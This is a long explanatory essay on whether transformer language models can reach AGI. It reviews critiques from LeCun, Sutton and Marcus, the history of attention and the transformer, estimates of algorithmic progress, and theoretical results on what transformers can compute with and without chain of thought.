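The largest JEPA predictor so far has 8 billion weights. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained it on data from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions. They then gave a real robot arm a picture of the desired result, with no training for the specific task. The arm grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. They also tested π0.5, a robot model that takes written instructions, which scored 5%, 0% and 53% on these tasks. The two systems had different training and kinds of instruction, so the comparison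 wasn't fair.

Smaller JEPA models are also improving quickly in simulation. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one network to both predict the world and propose actions. Success on tasks with a lot of physical contact rose from 28.6% with an earlier JEPA to 89.7%. When the goal was 100 steps away, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. These are good results for robotics, but they don't yet show that JEPA leads to AGI, because neither system can hold a conversation or prove a theorem.

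RoboJEPA's predictor is itself a transformer. It also takes its own predictions as input, so its errors can compound, as LeCun says a language model's do. Zholus and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model on sequences it had predicted itself. When they lengthened these from two steps to ten, the larger models became much better at steering the arm around an obstacle. The models' prediction error also falls predictably as computing power increases, though it may be near the lowest level the present data allow. If this line of work leads to AGI, LeCun will have been right about data and training, but AGI may still use transformers.

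### Sutton on learning without a goal

Many supporters of language models cite *The Bitter Lesson*, but its author, Rich Sutton, doesn't think language models lead to AGI. He explained why to Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a system learns to achieve them by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting.
2. Next-token prediction teaches a model what a person would say. Nothing that happens in the world afterwards shows whether saying it was a good idea.
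3. A model in use doesn't change its weights when events surprise it.
4. Language models therefore lack the kind of learning that intelligence requires, and systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them.

The second premise is about next-token training, and the third is about current practice, which Steven Byrnes also criticises for preventing lasting learning. A transformer could be the network inside the kind of agent Sutton wants.

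Sutton's view is consistent with his essay, because language models use enormous computing power, as he recommends there, but also absorb what people have already discovered, which he warns against. He expects them to become another case in which human knowledge helps at first and then holds the field back. Go is a good precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games. In 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But a Go program can play millions of games, each with a clear result, and nobody has a comparable simulator for running a company or treating a patient.

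The obvious reply to Sutton is that developers now follow imitation with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which gives a model a goal. Sutton told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the world behaves. That distinction is reasonable for proofs but less convincing for agents that learn by running code and seeing what it does, although a computer is still a much more orderly environment than a hospital.

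Imitation may also make learning from experience possible. A system that picked tokens at random from a list of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward. Pretraining makes success common enough for rewards to work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in October 2025 that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has prepared its brain, and Karpathy described pretraining as a "crappy" version of evolution. The Google researcher Adam Brown made the same comparison in a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, arguing that a simple objective can produce complex abilities.

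These replies answer the claim that language models can't have goals. They don't answer Sutton's complaint that a deployed model stops learning.

### Marcus on symbols and rules

Gary Marcus comes closer than LeCun or Sutton to an objection to the architecture. His argument goes back to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*:

1. People can learn rules that apply to anything, such as "the output is the same as the input".
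2. Neural networks learn associations between features of their training examples, and become unreliable when a new case differs too much from those examples.
3. General intelligence needs dependable rules.
4. Neural networks therefore need to be combined with symbolic machinery, such as explicit rules, variables and databases.

Marcus illustrated this with a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even, so the last digit was always 0. People who see 0010 → 0010 and 0100 → 0100 usually guess that 1111 → 1111. The network answered 1110. Training changes the connections from an input in proportion to that input's value, so the connections from the last digit never changed, and the network learned to make the last output 0.

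The example doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because attention can copy a vector from one position to another regardless of its contents. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described parts of transformers, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, even in random sequences. This is a simple rule with something like a variable in it. But following one general rule doesn't make a model reliable at following others. François Chollet's related doubt, about new kinds of problems, also concerns generalisation.

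Marcus found newer support in June 2025, when researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzle had around eight to ten discs, even when the prompt included a correct algorithm. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, which a conventional program of a few lines can list without error.

A language model can also write that program and run it, so both sides cite tool use as evidence. In July 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had proved him right, because they did much better when they could run code, which is symbolic. He was still sceptical in September 2026 and dismissed Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived.

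Tool use supports the claim that networks work better with symbolic machinery. But it counts against the stronger claim that language models are a dead end, because the transformer determines which program to write, writes it and interprets the result. Transformers also don't always need outside help to reason reliably. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language without tools. Marcus may be right that the network alone isn't enough, but language model systems already include tools.

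*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about data. They say language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise abstractions. For other fields, they propose first building explicit structures, such as graphs of medical facts, and using them to train small specialist models. A general model would pass each question to the right specialists.

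Another explanation for the strength of language models in mathematics and programming is that computers can check the answers, so reinforcement learning works well there. The two explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that have clear results but no ready-made abstractions. Astra's success in unfamiliar games without instructions favours the explanation based on checking. In any case, Belova and colleagues want to change the data and how models work together, and their specialists are still language models.

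### The middle position

Several leading researchers think AGI needs more ideas but expect to build on language models. In a survey published in 2025, most of the AI researchers who responded also doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough.

Demis Hassabis has said that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed" (quoted in *AGI, ASI, A*I*). In December 2025 he also said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He is therefore unsure whether scaling is enough, and is investing in both possibilities.

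Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. This is a serious criticism of current training, but it leaves open whether the remedy is a new architecture.

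Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents still lacked several abilities, including the ability to retain what they learn, and that these problems were difficult but solvable. He also expected AI in ten years to still be very large neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights to reduce error.

Sutskever and Karpathy gave these interviews about ten months before GPT-6 Astra was released, so the interviews don't show what either man thinks of the newest models. Their position is also hard to test, because almost any improvement could count as one of the missing ideas. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, made the more modest claim that "it's hard to know what we need". Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a major new idea for language models, but it didn't replace the transformer. A method that let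 models keep learning after training might not replace it either.

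## Where AI progress has come from

People who expect to reach AGI by experiment can cite more than a decade of building neural language systems by trial and measurement. The transformer was the biggest step in that period, and its designers published their reasons for the design along with their results.

### Attention before the transformer

In 2014 most neural networks for translation were recurrent, which means they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a vector after each word. One network read the source sentence, and a second wrote the translation from the first one's final vector. That vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck, because translations got much worse as sentences got longer.

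They kept a vector for every source word instead. Before writing each word of the translation, the second network scored all the source words for relevance, used softmax to turn the scores into weights, and took the weighted average of the vectors. To translate "European Economic Area" into French, it skipped ahead to "Area", wrote "zone", then worked backwards through the other two words. This method was called attention, and the transformer later used it with a simpler way of calculating the scores.

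Bahdanau and his co-authors tested their suspicion by training networks with and without attention on the same data. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches that of human translations. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. The network with attention also did as well on sentences of 50 words or more as on shorter ones, while the older design failed badly on long sentences. The experiment tested a specific diagnosis about vectors and sentence length rather than a theory of intelligence.

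*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) compared attention over the whole source sentence with attention over a small part of it. Systems using the second kind scored 5.0 points higher than systems without attention. Both kinds of attention still relied on recurrent networks.

### What the 2017 team worked out and what it tried

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the idea, and a year earlier he had helped to write a paper that used attention without recurrence for a different language task. The team gave three main reasons to expect the new design to work:

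- **Speed.** A recurrent network can't process a word until it has finished with the previous one. An attention layer processes all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.
- **Distance.** In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a 50-word sentence passes through 49 updates to reach the last. If each update kept 90% of a signal, only 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.6% would arrive. Attention connects any two words in one step.
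- **Cost.** For *n* tokens with vectors of length *d*, an attention layer needs roughly *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*². With 64 tokens and vectors of length 512, attention costs an eighth as much. Beyond 512 tokens it costs more.

The division by √*d* in the attention formula also came from a calculation. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. For *d* = 64, the standard deviation is 8. A token whose score is 8 higher than another's gets e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times the weight, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token and training can hardly adjust the scores. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 reduces that ratio to about 2.7. Other researchers had already found that dot-product attention did poorly with long vectors, and this calculation suggested why, and how to fix it.

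The team settled much of the rest by trial. Niki Parmar, one of the eight co-authors, tested "countless model variants". The published comparison includes these results for translation from English to German:

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (8 attention heads, 6 layers) | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys with 16 entries instead of 64 | 25.1 |
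| Learned position vectors instead of sine waves | 25.7 |
| 2 layers | 23.7 |
| No dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) | 24.6 |

A head is one of the attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The team used several because a single weighted average blurs different kinds of information together. But it had no way to calculate the best number, and the table shows that both 1 and 32 were worse than 8. The team also used sine waves to represent word positions because they thought these would make relative positions easier to learn, but vectors learned from scratch did practically as well.

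The larger version of the finished model scored 28.4, compared with 26.4 for the previous best system, a combination of several networks that had needed more than three times as much computation to train. The transformer also did well at analysing English grammar with little adjustment. Its designers were trying to improve translation, but Patel notes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the design turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images too. The search for higher scores did not lead in the wrong direction here, as Clune worries it can, although nobody could have known that from the translation scores.

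### Whether it could have come earlier

Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers had seen that attention could help networks train in parallel and carry information across long sequences.

The dates make this plausible. Attention was available in 2014. By the end of 2015 researchers also had the Adam training method and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Computers were fast enough too. Training the base transformer took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 12 hours on the team's eight chips. Eight Nvidia K40s, released in 2013, would have needed about 31 hours at the speed Vaswani and colleagues assumed for that chip.

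If Douglas is right, the transformer could have been found earlier by combining existing parts and testing the result, without a theory or faster machines. This supports the claim that experiment can find important designs, but it also suggests that experimenters can overlook one for years. The path looks clearer in hindsight, because a researcher in 2015 could have combined the available parts in many ways, and the combinations that failed are mostly forgotten.

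### An improvement without an explanation

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, later improved its feed-forward layers without knowing why the change worked. With *W*₁ and *W*₂ as its two matrices, the original layer turns a vector *x* into

max(*xW*₁, 0)*W*₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated versions, such as

(max(*xW*, 0) ⊗ *xV*)*W*₂

where ⊗ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The first vector acts as a gate. Where its entry is 0, it blocks the matching entry of the second vector, and where its entry is 2, it doubles it. The extra matrix *V* would make the layer larger, so Shazeer narrowed the gated layers by a third, which kept the number of weights and the computation the same.

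After full training, the original layer had a loss of 1.677. All five gated versions had a lower loss, and the lowest was 1.633. Replacing the step that zeroes negative numbers with a smoother function, without adding a gate, made the final loss slightly worse, so the improvement came from the gate. In shorter runs, the improvement was several times larger than the variation between repeated runs.

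Shazeer offered no explanation for why gated layers worked and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Developers made the layers a standard part of large language models anyway, relying for years on the measurements alone. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons for their success as poorly understood, and looked for an explanation in how gating affects the course of training.

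### How much the transformer mattered

Researchers usually measure progress in AI methods as an efficiency gain. A method with a gain of 10 needs a tenth of the computation that an older method needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 230 language models and found a total gain of about 20,000 over nine years. It credited the transformer with a gain of 7. Gains multiply, so the transformer's share of the total is log 7/log 20,000, or about 20%.

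In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading recurrent design before 2017. They trained both at small sizes, from 1.6 million weights up to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one.

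The advantage grew because the transformer made better use of each increase in computation. If halving the avoidable part of the loss takes 100 times as much computation for a transformer and 200 times as much for an LSTM, each halving doubles the transformer's advantage, from 8 times to 16 times to 32 times. The team also removed four later improvements from the transformer, including gated layers. This made it less efficient by about the same amount at every size.

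Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to about 10²² operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023, though the largest used far more. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounted for a factor of 352, or 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla result, which corrected the balance between model size and data, contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other innovations they considered made up the remaining 12%.

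The extrapolation is the weakest part of this work. It covers about five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI called it heroic. Epoch's reading of the team's results gave a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ operations, so the total depends heavily on how the curves are drawn. Researchers have also spent years learning to train transformers at large scale and hardly any time doing so for LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They left out newer recurrent designs, so their results show only that the transformer beat the LSTM.

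If architecture matters mostly at large scale, an innovation might look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test and prove valuable in a large one. Anyone searching for new designs by experiment might therefore reject the best candidate unless they have the resources to test it at the scale where its advantage appears.

### Data against model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, asked how much of the progress since 2019 came from better data. They chose a published model recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, the training method and its settings. The earliest recipe was OpenAI's GPT-2 and the latest was OLMo-2, an openly published model. They used the recipes to train models on different years' data with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

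At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from more careful selection. The 2019 data set contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 set came from far more of the web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text that would improve a model most.

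GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both transformers, so this comparison measures only improvements to the transformer since its invention, not how it performs against its rivals. The low figure for recipes is therefore compatible with the large gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Their experiments also suggest that later changes to the design brought modest gains.

Multiplying the published gains from individual improvements exaggerates progress. Patel and Han's two figures multiply to a gain of about 44 times over six years (12.0 × 3.7). But they also report that changing the data and the recipe together brought a gain of 1.57 times a year, which is only about 15 times over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. Multiplying the gains from separate innovations predicted a total of 21.7 times, but the innovations achieved only 7.9 times when used together.

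The tests also favour certain kinds of data. Models trained on a data set that included patents, scientific papers and computer code did worse than models trained on the 2019 set, but that material would probably be more useful on a programming test. Patel and Han add that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text. They also think better recipes have helped mainly by preventing failures in very large training runs, a benefit that an efficiency figure from small models doesn't include.

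MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) reports that, in a statistical study of 809 language models from 2022 to 2025, scale explained 80 to 90% of performance among the most advanced models. Companies' own techniques mattered considerably more among the rest. This study doesn't compare architectures either, because nearly all large language models of those years were transformers. Its result means that companies at the frontier differed mainly in how much computation they used, but they may all have depended on the same inventions.

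### Seventy-seven records

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows in more detail how researchers improve a model. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

METR classified every record by where its idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster, and ideas adapted from existing work made it another 3.0 times faster. Ideas invented during the contest made it only a further 1.6 times faster. The ideas that METR judged shallow or moderate in depth together made training about 21 times faster. One contestant gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released software library.

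But the contest also produced Muon, a training method that developers later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon reshapes each update to a weight matrix so that it has a similar effect in every direction, rather than acting mostly in a few. Its inventors drew on established mathematics and measured whether the method helped.

One researcher made METR's classification with the help of an AI model, and it involved a good deal of judgement. The record also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many ideas people tried for each success. Progress on a model with 124 million weights may not resemble progress on one a thousand times larger. Even so, the contest is good evidence that many small, shallow improvements can add up to a large one.

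### Byrnes's dissent

Steven Byrnes thinks people greatly exaggerate how fast the methods have improved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would mean a gain of about 16,000-fold (4⁷) in seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) agrees that the transformer was very important, but he estimates that all later improvements to the core learning algorithm have together brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

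He attributes much of the rest to better data and to engineering that makes a given method run well on particular machines. The gains from this engineering are limited, because no chip can do useful work more than 100% of the time. They can also be counted twice. If a company buys more chips, the chips may run less efficiently because they spend longer exchanging data. Engineers who restore that efficiency have done valuable work, but the growth in computing power already includes the gain.

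As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy could train to the level of GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these factors to show that his account is possible and did not measure them separately.

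Critics replied that recent models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot use dozens of techniques that Gundlach's team never tested. One critic also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two later families of models on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the computation. The critic took this as a sign of better methods, but Byrnes noted that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody has separated the two explanations. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. After the first round of criticism, he raised his estimate from a factor of 3 to 5 to a factor of about 10.

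The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold, but that includes gains from better data and from training after pretraining. Epoch also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the improvement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would imply a nearly millionfold gain, yet their designs are not very different. Byrnes's low figure for algorithms and Epoch's high figure for all the improvements combined could both be roughly right.

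### What theory has contributed

Theory has helped most with narrow questions about how networks train. In 2022, for example, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used μP (maximal update parametrisation) to solve the expensive problem of choosing training settings for large networks. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves in a single update. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, and nobody can afford to try dozens of values on a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

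The solution came from working out what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. In simplified form, the argument for most of the weight matrices is:

1. Adam, the usual training method, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its error signal.
2. Each output of a layer of width *n* is a sum of *n* products. An update tends to push these products in the same direction, so the output changes by about *n* times the learning rate.
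3. To keep that change the same size in a wider network, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/*n*.

If a learning rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, for example, the rate at a width of 8,192 should be 32 times smaller, or about 0.0003. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than OpenAI's published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

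The same analysis corrected the 2017 team's reasoning about attention. Dividing the dot products of queries and keys by √*d* is right if the two are independent, as they roughly are before training. Training makes them correlated, and their dot products then grow in proportion to *d*, so μP divides by *d* instead. Most developers kept using √*d*, which works well enough.

Developers have also relied on measured regularities, which can mislead. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws which implied that developers should put most of their extra computation into larger models rather than more data. OpenAI accordingly trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per weight. Two years later, the larger Chinchilla experiments corrected the mistake without a deeper theory, and implied that GPT-3 should have had about twenty tokens per weight. The earlier researchers had drawn their conclusions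 from models that were too small, and hadn't adjusted some training settings for size.

Ideas about minds played some part earlier. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on a simple picture of real ones, and reinforcement learning drew on the psychology of animal learning. These were useful starting points, but nobody could have derived a transformer from them. The theory that helped directly was a fragment of a predictive science of trained networks, covering bottlenecks, error signals and the effects of width, while AIXI and ACT-R contributed nothing to these designs.

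Progress so far has therefore needed local theory and careful measurement, but not a theory of intelligence. It has also depended on having a number to improve, such as a BLEU score, a loss or a training time. Past progress is therefore a better guide to future progress on abilities that researchers can measure easily than on those they can't.

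## What a transformer can and cannot compute

One objection to transformers is that a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of sequential steps before each token. Because this limit comes from the architecture, computer scientists can prove theorems about it that hold for every setting of the weights. The theorems are about expressivity, or what a transformer could compute with the right weights, whether or not training would find them.

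### One pass through the layers

A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of processing whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or a page of algebra. A longer input increases the amount of work done in parallel in each round, but not the number of rounds.

Computer scientists study this kind of computation with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in some bits (0s and 1s) and puts out one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

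- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that includes nontrivial problems such as multiplication and sorting. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs work. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. Attention is the hardest operation to replace because it averages over the whole input, but majority gates can compute that average without extra depth for longer inputs. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has fixed depth.

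The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Twenty bits are enough to give every position in a million-token input its own number, and doubling the input's length requires one more bit. Real hardware is more limited because it uses a fixed number of bits. In *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), David Chiang extended the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

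The limit is stricter for transformers with a fixed number of bits of precision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, in a single pass, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. None of them can tell in a single pass whether the number of 1s is odd or even for inputs of every length.

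These results apply only to exact answers on long enough inputs. A transformer may still solve the same problems for short inputs, or get most long ones right. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that their result doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output, as every chatbot does.

The transformer has this limit because it processes all the tokens at once, which is also what made it attractive in 2017. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the limit also applies to S4 and Mamba, two rival designs that look more like the older recurrent networks.

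### Tracking five cups

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and someone keeps swapping two of them. This example is adapted from the one Merrill and colleagues use:

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Cup A ends in position 5. There are only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements, so the task needs very little memory. It is hard because the order of the swaps matters. If the first two swaps had been reversed, A would have ended in position 3. Tracking a light switch is easier, because you only need to know whether the number of flips was odd or even.

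A transformer can shorten the work by combining swaps in pairs. It works out the joint effect of the first and second swaps, the third and fourth, and so on, at the same time. It then combines the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. This takes 3 rounds for 8 swaps, 10 for about a thousand and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so no fixed number of layers is enough for every sequence length.

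A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, but this is unlikely. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows logarithmically with the input's length. "Complete" means that every other problem in NC¹ can be translated into this one. If a circuit of fixed depth could track the cups, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Most experts believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved that even one problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

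For this task, the limit may not matter much in practice. In 2022 Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can combine steps in pairs as described above. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer model with the right weights could track the cups through about a million swaps in one pass. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict the arrangement after each swap learned to combine swaps in roughly this way. Other problems seem harder to shorten. For example, nobody knows how to work out the output of an arbitrary circuit in so few rounds.

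### What written steps add

A model can also track the cups by writing down the arrangement after each swap. To write each line, it needs only the previous line and the next swap, so tracking a thousand swaps takes a thousand lines but no more layers than tracking one.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens. It writes the output of one gate at a time, looking up the gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written. This works because each written token adds another pass through the layers.

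They also trained small transformers to track five objects. The transformers solved the task with written steps, but without them accuracy stayed mostly around 20%, which is what guessing among five positions would give. To test whether the written steps helped simply by giving the models more information during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back. Those models still did badly.

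The number of written tokens matters, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues, for precision that grows with the logarithm of the length:

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | If *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
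| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Tracking the cups, and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input |
| Proportional to *n*² | About 1 million | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | A million, a billion or more | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

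Writing a few intermediate tokens doesn't expand what a transformer can compute, because a circuit could try every possible sequence of those tokens in parallel. Ten binary tokens have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, but a thousand have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to try.

The last row covers nearly every calculation that computers do in practice. But Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for so many steps would often take too much computation. Some of their proofs use a simplified form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens, and a slightly modified way of rescaling vectors between layers.

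### Turing completeness

In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple model of a computer, now called a Turing machine. It has a fixed number of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. Given enough time, it can calculate anything any known computer can. A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that transformers are Turing complete under certain assumptions. Their transformer produces one vector for each step of the machine. It has no tape, so it reconstructs the tape from this record:

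1. A feed-forward layer applies the machine's rule for the current state and symbol, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction in which the head moves.
2. An attention layer adds up the moves so far to find the head's new position.
3. Another attention layer finds the last time the head was on that square and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

For example, suppose the head starts on square 0, moves right twice and then moves left. It is now on square 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It was last there after its first move, so the transformer looks up what the machine wrote at that point. The construction needs only one layer to read the input and three to produce the output.

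The proof unrealistically assumes that the network's numbers can have any number of digits, that attention can put all its weight on a single position, and that the model can produce any number of vectors. Pérez and colleagues show that the result fails if the precision is fixed, because there are then only finitely many position labels, so some positions in a long enough input must share one. Later proofs relax some of these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite one from 2026 that uses ordinary softmax attention and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

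No real transformer meets these conditions. Laptops aren't strictly Turing complete either, because their memory is finite, but they are still useful. A better reason for caution is that Turing completeness is common. Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules turn squares on a grid on and off, is Turing complete, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent.

### One transformer or an agent with memory

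If precision has to grow with the input, a longer input may need a different transformer. But developers release one model and expect it to handle every input. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what a single fixed transformer can compute on inputs of unlimited length.

There is a proof that a transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic correctly at every length, even with a chain of thought. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. But as the sums get longer, the labels for positions start to repeat, and the smallest attention weights round down to zero. Eventually the transformer can't tell one sum from another.

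Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. Qiao and colleagues showed that changing one earlier token in an input of *n* tokens changes the output of a transformer with *L* layers by at most

*C* × (ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*

where *C* is a constant that depends on the transformer. With two layers, and leaving out *C*, this is about 0.007 for a thousand tokens and 0.00001 for a million. But changing a single digit can change the answer to a sum. On long enough inputs, the transformer therefore can't keep preferring the right token by any fixed margin.

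The formula puts almost no limit on deep networks at realistic lengths. With 80 layers and *C* left out, (ln *n*)⁷⁹/*n* is greater than 1 for every input length from 3 to about 10²¹² tokens.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that if a problem has few acceptable chains of thought, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that solves it at every length. They left open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing complete without such conditions.

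They then proved that an agent with external memory is Turing complete, even if its transformers have fixed precision. The memory holds the current state of the problem. In each cycle, one transformer chooses the next small step, a second carries it out, and a simple tool writes the result back to memory. The same transformer can do both jobs. Given 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3, for example, the agent first works out 5 − 1 and stores 2 + 2 × 4 + 3, then continues until only 13 is left. The transformers never have to do a long calculation all at once, but the memory must be able to grow without limit.

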